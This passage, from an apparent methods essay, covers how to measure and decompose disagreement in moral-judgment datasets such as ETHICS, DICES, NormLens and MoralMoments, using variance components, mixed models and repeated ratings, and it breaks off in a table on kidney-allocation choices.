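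The 2020 dataset ETHICS shows how a builder can produce agreement at every stage. For its short everyday scenarios, Hendrycks and colleagues asked each writer for one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not, and steered writers away from subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Much of the variation between items therefore existed before anyone rated them. Five other workers then relabeled each scenario, and the team kept it if at least four agreed. Elsewhere in the dataset, a character trait stayed in only if all three workers who checked it agreed, and a ranking of pleasant and unpleasant events needed a majority of seven.

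Five votes are too few to establish a consensus. If a population splits exactly in half over a scenario and five people vote independently, at least four of them will agree in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 37.5% of the time. Some divisive scenarios will therefore pass the filter, and their votes will overstate how much people agree. To measure agreement on the remaining scenarios, a researcher needs new raters, such as those Machidon and colleagues used.

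The longer Reddit scenarios had to reach 95% agreement, measured as a share of the upvotes on comments. The team also released about 1,000 contentious posts, on which the leading verdict had no more than about 60% of the upvotes. Posts between 60% and 95% are in neither set. An agreement figure for the two sets combined would mostly reflect how many posts of each kind a researcher included. Filtering also limits comparisons between cultures, since the Indian workers who later relabeled part of ETHICS saw only items that had already passed a filter based on Western raters.

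### Items as a sample

Unless a claim is limited to the scenarios in a dataset, it requires an assumption about other scenarios. For example, the claim that a model "predicts human moral judgment" also covers situations outside the dataset. It therefore treats the dataset's scenarios as a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) illustrates the problem with ignoring this. It compares five AI models on four safety benchmarks, with each model run inside four kinds of surrounding software. Treating benchmarks and software as samples gives a coefficient of 0.25 for telling the models apart, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. Treating those four benchmarks as the only ones of interest would have counted this variance as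 signal. Even with twelve benchmarks and eight kinds of software, the projected coefficient is only 0.51.

Some features of a dataset can reasonably stay fixed. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, every form of the test includes the same two types of task, but the prompts within each type change. The analysis treats the task types as fixed and the prompts as a sample. An analysis of a moral dataset could likewise treat topics (family, money, work) as fixed and the scenarios under each topic as a sample.

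The population that the scenarios represent is harder to define, because there's no list of all moral situations to sample from. Dataset builders can usually defend only claims about further items produced by the same procedure, so it's worth recording that procedure in detail, including how many items were rejected. Builders also need to mark which items are related. Many ETHICS scenarios, for example, come in near-identical pairs with opposite labels, so 1,000 of them provide less independent evidence than 1,000 separate scenes would.

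### What existing datasets can separate

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) comes closest among these datasets to a textbook crossed design, though it concerns safety and not morality as such. In it, 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other faults, and the team recruited similar numbers from each combination of age group and ethnic group. Each row of the data carries a rater identifier, so an analyst can separate the variation in ratings into differences between conversations, differences in raters' strictness and a remainder, and can compare groups.

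In DICES-350, each person judged each conversation only once, so lasting disagreement between raters can't be separated from raters' own inconsistency. The team excluded 19 raters from its analysis, including people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. Some of them may have been lenient, so excluding them affects the estimate of strictness. The data include these raters, so others can run the analysis with and without them. Aroyo and colleagues also drew half the conversations from those already labeled safe and half from those labeled unsafe. If the earlier label fully determined how a conversation was rated, this even split would produce about five times as much variance between items as a set in which 5% were unsafe. A coefficient from DICES-350 is therefore a poor guide to ordinary chatbot traffic, where unsafe replies are presumably much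 rarer. A companion set of 990 conversations adds raters in India, but each rater saw only part of it.

NormLens, the image dataset from *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, keeps disputed items and sorts them by how many different answers they received. A language model proposed actions that would be fine in one setting and wrong in another, software matched the settings to photographs, and five people judged each pair as wrong, okay or impossible to carry out. Another worker then reviewed each explanation, and the team dropped judgments whose explanations that worker rejected. Based on the remaining judgments, 934 situations were unanimous, 1,049 had two different answers, and 230 had all three. The team left those 230 out of its tests. Because only one person reviewed each explanation, the review may have removed some sincere dissent along with the nonsense. In 397 of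 the 934 unanimous situations, raters agreed that the action was impossible, which is a judgment about what can happen in the picture, not about morality.

Reddit offers far more judgments per item. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called MoralMoments from 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas, or about 400 each. They chose the dilemmas partly because they were divisive. In 105 of them, the minority verdict had between 30% and 50% of the comments, so the dataset's average level of disagreement reflects this selection and doesn't represent Reddit as a whole.

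With so many comments, a researcher can measure very precisely how divided the commenters are on each dilemma. It is harder to tell why they are divided, because people choose which posts to comment on and can read earlier verdicts first. Chen and colleagues tested the influence of seeing others' verdicts in an experiment with 2,159 people. When participants were asked a second time, 15.9% of judgments changed or became less confident among those who had seen how Reddit had split, compared with 5.3% among those who had seen no social information. The team counted comments instead of upvotes partly because votes tend to accumulate on the leading verdict. ETHICS relied on those upvotes, so its 95% threshold may have required less independent agreement than it seems to.

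In the experiment, participants each judged two randomly chosen dilemmas and made their first judgments before seeing any social information. Two dilemmas per person give very little information about any individual, but with 2,159 people an analyst can estimate how much strictness varies by checking whether those who blame the writer of one post also tend to blame the writer of another.

| Dataset | Who judged what | What an analyst can separate | What stays merged or missing |
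|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short everyday scenarios (2020) | Five relabelers per scenario; disputed scenarios removed | Clearly wrong acts from acts that are not | All sources of disagreement, since the file has one label per scenario |
| NormLens (2023) | Five people per situation; three possible answers | Unanimous from divided situations; moral splits from splits over feasibility | Interaction and occasion noise; strictness too, unless identifiers link a person's answers |
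| DailyDilemmas items, re-annotated (2026) | Three people, all 100 dilemmas | Items, strictness and remainder, roughly; verdicts from a factual question | Interaction and occasion noise; effects of wording and country |
| MoralMoments, Reddit comments (2026) | Self-selected commenters, about 400 verdicts per dilemma | More divided from less divided dilemmas | Strictness, interaction, social influence and choice of post |
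| MoralMoments, first survey judgments (2026) | 2,159 people, two random dilemmas each | Items and strictness | Interaction and occasion noise; effects of wording |
| DICES-350 (2023; safety) | 123 people, all 350 conversations | Items, strictness and remainder; differences between US groups | Interaction and occasion noise; effects of wording and country |

None of these designs varies the wording of a scenario while holding its content and raters constant, so their item components all include an unknown amount of item-by-wording variance.

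### Missing facts and conflicting values

Raters may disagree about the elevator scene because the description leaves out facts or because their values conflict, and the rater-by-item interaction includes both kinds of disagreement. Dataset builders need to separate the two because a better description can resolve only the first.

The easiest method is to offer raters an answer that isn't a verdict. Of the 1,049 situations in NormLens with two answers, only 322 split between "wrong" and "okay". In the other 727, at least one person thought the action impossible. If the form had offered only "wrong" and "okay", those people would have had to pick one, and their disagreement with the others would have looked like a difference in values. Commenters on the Reddit forum can answer "INFO" if they can't judge without knowing more. Chen and colleagues needed two opposing sides, so they excluded these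 comments. A dataset builder could keep them and use their share of each post's comments as a rough measure of how underspecified the post is.

Researchers can also ask raters a factual question about the same scene. *Moral Safety in LLMs* adapted 100 everyday dilemmas from *DailyDilemmas*, a published collection, for three annotators. In one, a teacher sees a close friend and colleague bullying students and must decide whether to report it. The annotators chose an action and said which action would be better for the friend. They agreed almost perfectly on who benefits (a kappa of 0.92), which suggests that they understood whose interests were at stake. They could still have differed over other facts, such as how likely the bullying was to continue.

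The annotators then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. In the teacher's case, if the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher loses the job, while reporting ends the friendship. Kappa for the choice of action rose only from 0.32 to 0.36, and average agreement between two annotators rose from 66% to 68%. This suggests that not knowing the consequences was not the main cause of the disagreement. The evidence is fairly weak, because there were only three annotators, and the consequences were in the same spreadsheet row as the dilemma, so annotators could have read them before making their first choice. The added facts also may not have been the ones they were unsure about.

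A stronger test specifies the fact that raters may be imagining differently. For the elevator scene, a builder could write one version in which the person running is a colleague on crutches and another in which it's a stranger with plenty of time. Suppose the three raters, who gave the vague original 4, 5 and 9, give the crutches version 8, 8 and 9 and the stranger version 3, 4 and 4. In that case, they had been imagining different scenes when they rated the original. If Rater 3 still gives the stranger version a 9 while the others stay at 3 and 4, a difference in values is the more likely explanation. The test depends on the spread within each version, because a new fact can shift everyone's rating without reducing their disagreement. Raters should see the versions in random order and some time apart, so that they don't just adjust their previous answer.

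### A crossed core and a sparse set

Having every rater judge thousands of scenarios in every wording would cost too much. A dataset builder can instead have every rater judge every wording of a small core of scenarios, then collect only a few judgments on each scenario in a larger set. The sizes below only illustrate the structure.

Suppose a project has 2,040 scenarios and 30 raters, 15 in each of two countries. The builder draws 40 scenarios at random for the core, before any consensus filter, and writes each in two wordings. In the first session, every rater judges all 40, with the wording of each chosen at random. A few weeks later, the same raters judge the 40 again, ten in the wording they saw before and thirty in the other one. Changes in their judgments of the ten repeated scenarios measure occasion noise. Changes on the other thirty combine occasion noise with the effect of wording,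 so an analyst can subtract the noise to get the wording effect. The core needs 2,400 judgments. It supports a comparison of these two countries, but two are too few to generalize to others.

For each of the other 2,000 scenarios, a computer picks two raters at random from each country. This takes 8,000 judgments, instead of the 60,000 needed for every rater to judge every scenario, and leaves 87% of the possible rater–scenario pairs empty. Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove simulated designs with 83% to 99% of the pairs empty in *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, for a Dutch study of how reliably officers assess young offenders. The reliability estimates were almost unbiased in all of these designs. With a fixed budget of 384 ratings, teams of two or four raters per case gave slightly more precise estimates than teams of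 eight, because smaller teams could cover more cases. Overlap between teams made little difference, as long as each rater saw more than one case. The simulations had no wording or country facet, so they support using the sparse set, but the finer distinctions have to come from the core.

This plan requires random assignment. The methods that ten Hove and colleagues recommend for incomplete data work because the researcher decides in advance which ratings will be missing. If raters pick their own scenarios, as Reddit users do, people with strong views on infidelity may mostly judge scenarios about infidelity, and which ratings are missing would then depend on the opinions being studied.

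A builder who wants more contested scenarios in the core can oversample them, but should record the sampling rates so that an analyst can weight the results back to the full set. Collecting the core first also makes sense. ten Hove and colleagues describe a similar sequence for a project with 600 videos, where six assistants first rate 60 of them, two to a video, and the results determine how many raters the rest will need. Since raters in the sparse set also overlap, an analyst can later estimate the raters' strictness and the remainder there and compare both with the core. A much larger remainder in the sparse set could mean that the core scenarios were unusually easy or that the raters were getting tired.

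## Estimating the variance components

The crossed core yields 2,400 judgments, each stored with its item, wording, country, rater and session. To estimate the variance components, an analyst writes a model with one term for each source of variation and finds the variances that best account for the ratings. A calculator is enough for three raters and four acts. Adding countries, wordings and empty cells makes software necessary, but the reasoning is the same.

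### From mean squares to a mixed model

The original panel's mean squares were 20 for items, 4 for raters and 2 for the remainder, and a little subtraction turned them into components of 6, 0.5 and 2. The same subtraction works for any fully crossed table of items and raters, because the mean squares have these expected values:

- MS(items) = σ²(remainder) + number of raters × σ²(item)
- MS(raters) = σ²(remainder) + number of items × σ²(rater)
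- MS(remainder) = σ²(remainder)

Putting in the panel's numbers gives 20 = 2 + 3 × 6 and 4 = 2 + 4 × 0.5.

A mixed model gets to the same answer by another route. It combines fixed effects, which the analyst estimates one by one, with random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from a distribution and describes by their variance. For the panel, the only fixed effect is the overall mean. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model is:

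`rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | rater)`

The first 1 stands for the overall mean. The term `(1 | item)` lets each item sit above or below that mean, `(1 | rater)` does the same for each rater, and the software adds the remainder automatically. By default it uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, with a correction for estimating the mean from the same data. On the original panel, REML also gives 6, 0.5 and 2.

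With more facets, calculating each component requires more subtraction, but the two methods still agree closely. Petersen's online textbook *Principles of Psychological Assessment* analyzes a small dataset both ways. Six people answer four items on two occasions, and one of the 48 scores is missing. The third column below shows the components calculated from the textbook's mean squares as if no score were missing.

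| Source | Mean square | Component from mean squares | Component from mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 22.59 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| Item | 39.72 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Occasion | 14.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Person-by-item | 2.37 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Person-by-occasion | 1.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Item-by-occasion | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Residual | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016) likewise reports nearly identical components from REML and analysis of variance. The mixed model is more practical because mean squares work best when every cell of the table holds the same number of ratings, and 87% of the cells in the sparse set are empty. A mixed model takes the data as a list with one row per rating, so empty cells have no rows.

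### The full model

For raters who live in different countries and judge items in several wordings, the model is:

X = μ + i + c + r:c + ic + ir:c + w + iw + rw:c + e

X is one rating and μ is the overall mean. The letters i, c, r and w stand for item, country, rater and wording. A colon means "within", so r:c is a rater within a country, and two letters together mark an interaction. The last term, e, is occasion noise.

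Suppose a rater gives the elevator scene a 9. The model treats that 9 as a sum, which might look like this:

| Term | Contribution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean (μ) | 5.0 | The average over all acts, people and wordings |
| Item (i) | +1.0 | Closing the doors is worse than the average act |
| Country (c) | +0.2 | People in this rater's country are a little harsher about everything |
| Rater within country (r:c) | +0.8 | This rater is stricter than most compatriots |
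| Country-by-item (ic) | +0.3 | This country minds closing the doors more than its general harshness predicts |
| Rater-by-item within country (ir:c) | +1.2 | This rater minds it more than strictness and country together predict |
| Wording (w) | −0.1 | This style of telling makes all acts sound slightly milder |
| Item-by-wording (iw) | +0.4 | For this act, though, the style makes things sound worse |
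| Rater-by-wording (rw:c) | −0.2 | This rater is a bit gentler than usual when reading this style |
| Occasion noise (e) | +0.4 | On another day the same rater would have answered slightly differently |

Nobody can observe these contributions directly, and they can barely be estimated for a single rating. The analyst instead estimates their variances. If the contributions are uncorrelated, as the model assumes, their variances add up to the total variance of a single rating.

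"Wording" means a style that the builder applies to every item, such as telling the scene in the first or third person. If each item has its own paraphrases, wording and item-by-wording merge into one component. The model also omits the country-by-wording, country-by-item-by-wording, and rater-by-item-by-wording interactions, which the running example sets to zero. In real data, omitting them moves much of their variance into the residual.

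The lme4 version is longer than the formula for the panel but no harder to read:

`rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | country) + (1 | rater) + (1 | item:country) + (1 | item:rater) + (1 | wording) + (1 | item:wording) + (1 | rater:wording)`

In lme4, a colon combines two labels, so `item:rater` gives each pairing of an item and a rater its own effect. The formula works only if every rater has a unique code. If each country numbers its raters from 1, the software will treat Rater 1 in Kenya and Rater 1 in Peru as the same person, and the strictness component will be wrong without any error message.

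The number of variance components grows quickly as facets are added. Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that a design crossing the object of measurement with two facets has seven components, and that the last, the three-way interaction, can't be separated from the residual. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) cross classroom transcripts, rubric items, language models and prompts, which gives fourteen terms plus a four-way interaction that they can't distinguish from noise. They also decompose the squared gap between a language model's score for a lesson and how much the teacher's students learned. The choice of model and prompt accounts for only 15% of that error. Researchers could use the same method on a moral dataset with a trusted standard to find out where a model's errors come from.

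### The running example

From here on, the worked example is a larger invented survey instead of the three-person panel. Raters in several countries judge everyday acts, in several wordings and on more than one occasion. An analyst has rescaled the ratings so that a single rating has a total variance of 1.00, which makes each component a share of the total variance. To make these shares easier to picture, the third column converts them to points on a 0-to-10 scale. Each entry is the square root of the component multiplied by 3, the assumed standard deviation of single ratings in points.

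| Source | Component | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Country | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Rater within country | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Country-by-item | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Rater-by-item within country | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| Wording | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Item-by-wording | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Rater-by-wording | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Occasion noise | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **3.0** |

In the table, about two-fifths of the variation in ratings comes from some acts striking people everywhere as worse than others. Slightly more than a fifth comes from people giving different ratings when asked the same question again. The next largest part, 17%, is lasting disagreement between people in the same country about particular acts. For example, one person is hard on small lies and easy on unpaid debts, while another is the reverse. Differences in raters' general strictness account for much less,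 at 6%. Countries hardly differ in overall harshness (2%) and differ a little more in which acts they judge especially harshly (5%). Rephrasing the scenarios barely changes the average rating, but it shifts the ratings of particular acts by about as much as raters differ in general strictness.

The components also predict how far apart two ratings of the same act will typically be. If one person judges the same wording twice, only occasion noise can differ, and the typical gap (the root mean square difference) is 2.0 points. It is 2.3 points if the second judgment uses another wording. Two people who read the same wording differ by 2.9 points if they are from the same country and by 3.1 if they are from different countries. Most of the gap between people from different countries is therefore also found between people from the same country, and a good part of it is found when one person rates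 the same act twice.

None of these figures comes from real moral judgments, and a real dataset could look quite different. The closest real counterpart is Jaeger and Wilks (2023), *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, in which 836 participants in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia judged how much moral concern people, animals and other entities deserve. The entity, the judge and the interaction between the two each explained a substantial part of the variance, and the interaction explained as much as either of the others. In the running example, by contrast, the item component is more than six times the component for raters' strictness.

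### Shared and idiosyncratic judgment

In 2020, Joel Martinez, Friederike Funk and Alexander Todorov tested whether this kind of analysis gives sensible answers when the right answer is roughly known in advance. They studied judgments of beauty rather than morality, using three sets of 50 images that they expected to produce very different patterns: photographs of faces, computer-generated 3-D objects, and squares filled with random colored blocks. Each of 124 online participants rated every image in one set twice, from 1 (not at all beautiful) to 7 (extremely beautiful).

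| Images | Correlation between one person's two ratings | Correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Random patterns | 0.07 | 0.00 |

People have stable and partly shared tastes in faces, stable but private tastes in these objects, and hardly any stable taste in colored noise. Martinez and colleagues then fitted a mixed model with terms for rater, image, block (first or second round) and their pairwise interactions. As expected, the image component was sizable for faces and near zero for the other two sets. The rater-by-image component was large for faces and objects but not for colored noise, where the only systematic variation was between raters.

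To sum up the split in one number, they used the beholder index, which Johannes Hönekopp had proposed in 2006 for the attractiveness of faces. In the form they report, it is the shared part of judgment divided by the shared and private parts together:

shared index = σ²(image) / [σ²(image) + σ²(rater-by-image)]

A value above 0.5 means that shared taste contributes more. The formula has no term for occasion noise, so the index needs at least two sets of ratings from each person, as *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024) points out. With only one set, noise would be counted as private taste. Martinez and colleagues also reanalyzed older data in which students had rated each face ten times, and found an index of about 0.5.

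Hönekopp's index has a second version that adds the rater component to the private part. Researchers disagree about which version is right. Someone who rates every face two points above average may find people unusually beautiful, or may just tend to use the upper end of the scale. *Warm, lively, rough?* (2020), a study of how people describe artworks, presents both interpretations without strongly favoring either.

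The same dispute applies to moral strictness. Within one country, the running example has an item component of 0.45 (0.40 plus the country's own 0.05) and an interaction of 0.17, so the shared index is 0.73. Counting strictness as disagreement lowers it to 0.66. The random patterns are a good reason for caution, because people with no stable opinion about any particular pattern still differed in their general level of rating. A strictness component can therefore reflect a habit of using the scale. But a person who extends moral concern to insects, rivers and robots alike surely disagrees with one who extends it to none of them, and that disagreement also appears in the model as a difference in general level. It is sensible to report the strictness component separately and state whether the index counts it as disagreement.

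It would help to check whether raters' strictness predicts their answers to questions that don't use the rating scale. If raters who score all acts high also recommend harsher penalties, or call more acts "wrong" when they can only answer yes or no, their strictness is probably more than a habit of choosing high numbers. A few acts that nearly everyone judges the same way can provide another check, since someone who gives a 4 to holding the elevator for a stranger is likely to be using the scale oddly.

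How much of a judgment is shared also depends on the question. Martinez and colleagues found almost no agreement about which of the 3-D objects were beautiful and extremely high agreement about which looked dangerous. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) compared types of judgment and sets of faces. In an earlier version of the paper, shared variance was larger than idiosyncratic variance for simple judgments such as masculinity, and smaller for complex ones such as trustworthiness. "Did he break a promise?" and "Is he a bad person?" may well differ in the same way, so components estimated for one moral question shouldn't be used for another.

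*Analytic Racecraft* (2024) has since applied the method to ratings of how racist anti-immigrant tweets are, which are closer to moral data. It argues that comparing averages by race creates illusory group differences. Comparing averages by country carries the same risk, because two national averages can differ reliably even when the two populations' judgments overlap almost entirely, as they would in the running example.

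### Yes-or-no judgments

Many moral datasets record only "wrong" or "not wrong". A vote of this kind has no spread of its own to decompose, because its variance depends entirely on the share of people voting "wrong". It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Analysts therefore usually switch to a logistic mixed model, which adds up the effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "wrong" divided by the chance of "not wrong":

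log-odds of "wrong" = overall level + item effect + rater effect

There's no remainder in this equation. To get one, imagine that each rater has a hidden leaning on each item, made up of the same three terms plus random noise, and votes "wrong" whenever the leaning is above zero. The logistic model is equivalent to giving that noise a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or 3.29. Nobody estimates this figure. Votes reveal only which side of zero a leaning falls on, so doubling every leaning would produce exactly the same data, and the model needs some fixed quantity to set the unit. The share of variance due to items is then:

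σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + 3.29]

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 132 people to choose between keeping and breaking a moral rule in 20 dilemmas, each shown in one of four versions. They report "substantial variance in intercepts" of 0.55 for participants and 1.25 for scenarios, where an intercept is the amount by which one participant or scenario shifts the log-odds. These figures appear to be standard deviations, not variances, because the paper labels them σ and the corresponding variances σ².

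We can use the reported standard error of the overall intercept, 0.299, to check whether 0.55 (for participants) and 1.25 (for scenarios) are standard deviations or variances. Its square should be the scenario variance divided by the 20 scenarios, plus the participant variance divided by the 132 participants, plus about 0.009 for random noise in the votes, judging by the standard errors of the context effects. If the two figures are variances, the standard error comes out at 0.27. If they are standard deviations, the sum is 0.078 + 0.002 + 0.009 = 0.089, and its square root is 0.30, which fits the reported value.

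| Source | Variance | Share | Share if the figures were variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.55² = 0.30 | 6% | 11% |
| Scenarios | 1.25² = 1.56 | 30% | 25% |
| Latent residual | 3.29 | 64% | 65% |

The mistaken reading nearly doubles the participants' share, and it's easy to make, since software commonly prints variances and standard deviations in adjacent columns.

Converted from log-odds to probabilities, the model's estimates imply a 61% chance that a typical participant chooses to break the rule in the basic version of a typical scenario. The chance is 84% for a scenario one standard deviation above average and 31% for a scenario one standard deviation below. For participants one standard deviation above or below average, facing a typical scenario, it is 73% or 47%. Choices therefore varied considerably more between dilemmas than between participants. Both components could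 be larger in a broader study, because the participants were mostly young and European and the dilemmas came from a set designed to be ambiguous.

The shares describe participants' hidden leanings. In this model, two participants' leanings on the same scenario correlate at 0.30, but their votes would correlate at only about 0.2, because reducing a leaning to yes or no loses information. A 30% share from a logistic model is similar in kind to a share from 0-to-10 ratings, but comparing it with a share computed directly from zeros and ones would be misleading.

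Because the residual is fixed at 3.29, the size of the other components also depends on whether participants judge scenarios more than once. Sauter and Schirmer showed each participant each scenario once, so their residual includes lasting disagreement about particular scenarios, but it stays at 3.29 and the other components shrink instead. In the running example, the item component is 0.40, the interaction is 0.17 and occasion noise is 0.22. If the residual contains only noise, the item component on the log-odds scale is 0.40/0.22 × 3.29, or about 6.0. Without repeated judgments, the residual also contains the interaction, and the same item differences give a component of 0.40/0.39 × 3.29, or about 3.4. The shares barely change, but raw log-odds components from two studies with different designs aren't comparable.

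The many-facet Rasch model also uses the log-odds scale. Mike Linacre developed it in the late 1980s, and testing organizations often use it for essays and oral exams. In a moral dataset, it would set the log-odds of a rating falling in one category rather than the one just below equal to the item's wrongness plus the rater's severity minus a threshold for that step of the scale. The model estimates a severity for each rater and a score for each item, corrected for the severity of whoever judged it. This correction is useful in a sparse dataset where some acts happen to draw harsh raters. A variance-components analysis instead estimates the size of each source of disagreement across the whole population. The bigger difference for moral data is that the basic Rasch model has no term for the rater-by-item interaction. Steady dissent therefore shows up as misfit, and the usual response to a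 misfitting rater is to investigate, retrain or drop that person. In the running example, a team that did this thoroughly would remove the 17% of the variance that consists of sincere disagreement. Analysts can add terms for interactions, but they have to decide to look for them.

### How estimates fail

Software nearly always returns a number for each component. Several of the ways in which that number can be wrong leave visible signs.

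The most obvious sign is a negative variance estimate. In the textbook data above, the mean square for item-by-occasion (0.75) is smaller than the residual mean square (0.86), so the estimate by subtraction is −0.02. The mixed model can't go below zero and gives 0.002. The choice of method matters more for the second three-person panel, whose rater component came out at −0.8. Setting that component to zero by hand leaves 5.6 for items and 3.3 for the remainder. REML also sets it to zero but re-estimates the other two, giving 5.8 and 2.5. lme4 flags such a result with a message that the fit is "singular". A small negative or zero estimate usually means that the true component is small or that the study had too few raters or wordings to detect it, so a zero doesn't prove that a source of disagreement is absent. A large negative estimate suggests a mistake in the model, such as treating nested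 raters as crossed.

Most moral datasets include too few countries to estimate the country component precisely. Each country counts as one observation for this estimate, however many people it supplies. Even if each country's average were known perfectly, an estimate of 0.02, as in the running example, would have a 95% interval for the true variance of 0.005 to 0.79 with three countries and 0.009 to 0.07 with ten. An estimate that changes sharply when the analyst leaves out one country may be unreliable.

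With only two or three countries, it's more honest to treat them as fixed and make no claim about others. In the calculation Huebner and colleagues describe, the interaction between the object of measurement and the fixed facet, divided by the number of conditions, then counts as signal instead of error. For three fixed countries in the running example, the signal becomes 0.40 + 0.05/3, or 0.417. They also describe a multivariate version, which would estimate separate item, rater and remainder components for each country, as well as the correlation between the countries' item scores. This can show, for example, that raters in one country disagree with each other twice as much as raters in another, which a single pooled component would hide.

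Ceiling effects are harder to spot because they turn one kind of disagreement into another. Suppose one rater gives four acts 4, 6, 8 and 10, and another is exactly two points stricter. The stricter rater would give 6, 8, 10 and 12, but the scale stops at 10. Without the limit, the rater component would be 2 and the remainder zero. With it, the rater component falls to 1 and a remainder of 0.5 appears, although the raters still differ only in strictness. The problem is visible in a plot of each item's spread against its mean, where the spread shrinks toward the ends of the scale. An ordinal model reduces the problem by treating 10 as "this bad or worse". Unanimous votes cause the equivalent problem in yes-or-no data. If every rater calls an act wrong, the votes can't show whether its log-odds are 4 or 40, and a dataset full of such acts can produce an enormous item component that reflects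 the assumed bell curve more than the data.

The estimates may give no sign that an interaction is hidden in the residual. If the running example's raters had judged each act once, in one wording, the analysis would return a residual of 0.39 (0.17 of lasting disagreement and 0.22 of noise) and an item component of 0.46, which includes item-by-wording. An analyst who requests the rater-by-item term will get an error from lme4's function for numerical ratings, because there are as many combinations of rater and item as there are ratings. The function for yes-or-no votes may return a value, but that value has no meaning when there is only one vote per combination.

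Even a well-designed study can leave wide intervals. When Martinez and colleagues used only two of the ten rounds of face ratings, the shared index ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 depending on which two they picked, so the same people could appear to have mostly private or mostly shared taste. The estimates stabilized after about six rounds. In their simulations, 100 raters judging ten images gave about as precise an estimate of raters' consistency as 20 raters judging 20 images, which suggests that a dataset builder with only a handful of scenarios can't compensate by recruiting many more raters.

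The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is a poor measure of uncertainty in a variance component. Variance estimates have a long upper tail, particularly when they rest on few conditions, and the lower end of a symmetric interval often falls below zero. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* omits standard errors for this reason, quoting the statistician Douglas Bates, who calls them "woefully inadequate". A parametric bootstrap is a better option. The analyst simulates a thousand or so new datasets from the fitted model, re-estimates the components in each, and reports the range that covers the middle 95%. This takes a few lines of code, and the intervals for the country and wording components will often be too wide to support strong claims about them.

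## Separating stable disagreement from inconsistency

Raters can differ in how strict they are, in which acts they find worse, and in how reliably they repeat their own answers. If each person rates each act only once, researchers can separate out strictness, but they can't tell the other two apart without asking the same people the same questions again.

### What a second answer adds

Suppose Rater 3 from the original panel rates the acts again a few weeks later. The table lists Rater 3's original scores next to the scores predicted from Rater 3's strictness and each act's average. The last two columns show two possible sets of scores from the second session.

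| Act | Predicted | First session | Second session, stable views | Second session, no settled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penny | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra change | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Elevator | 7 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Wallet | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Mean** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rater 3 is equally strict throughout. In one case, Rater 3 consistently minds the elevator doors more than most people do and the extra change less. In the other, both deviations reverse in the second session, so the first-session scores don't reflect a lasting view of either act. Those scores are identical in the two cases, so analyzing them alone can't distinguish one case from the other.

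If each person rates every act twice, half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates occasion noise. Correlations give the same information. In the running example, if everyone reads the same wording, one person's two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.76 across acts, and the ratings of two people from the same country would correlate at 0.57. The difference of 0.19 is due to lasting disagreement about particular acts, and the 0.24 difference between 0.76 and a perfect correlation is due to noise. If each person rated each act only once, only the 0.57 correlation could be calculated.

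The gap depends on what people are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the two correlations were 0.62 and 0.37 for how dominant a face looked, but 0.87 and 0.79 for its gender.

Inconsistency can also affect a whole session. Someone in a bad mood may judge every act more harshly that day, which differs from changing their judgment of one act. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* uses a judge-by-time term to model such shifts. An analyst whose data include repeated moral judgments can add the equivalent term, `(1 | rater:session)`.

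### Who should get the kidney

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated moral choices. Online participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Study One recruited 30 people and described patients by life expectancy gained, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. Study Two recruited 82 and used years gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

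Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The team designed three of the six to be easy and three to be divisive, and shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. Many people dropped out, so the analysis covers only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

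Stability here is the share of presentations on which a person chose the patient they picked more often. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who decided 20 presentations by coin toss would average about 59%. The table compares stability with agreement, the share of all choices that went to the more popular patient. The last column is a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations.

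| Pair | Agreement between people | Stability within people | Share of variance due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, easy 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | Nearly all |
| Study One, easy 2 | 99.5% | 99.5% | Nearly all |
| Study One, easy 3 | 99.0% | 98.9% | Nearly all |
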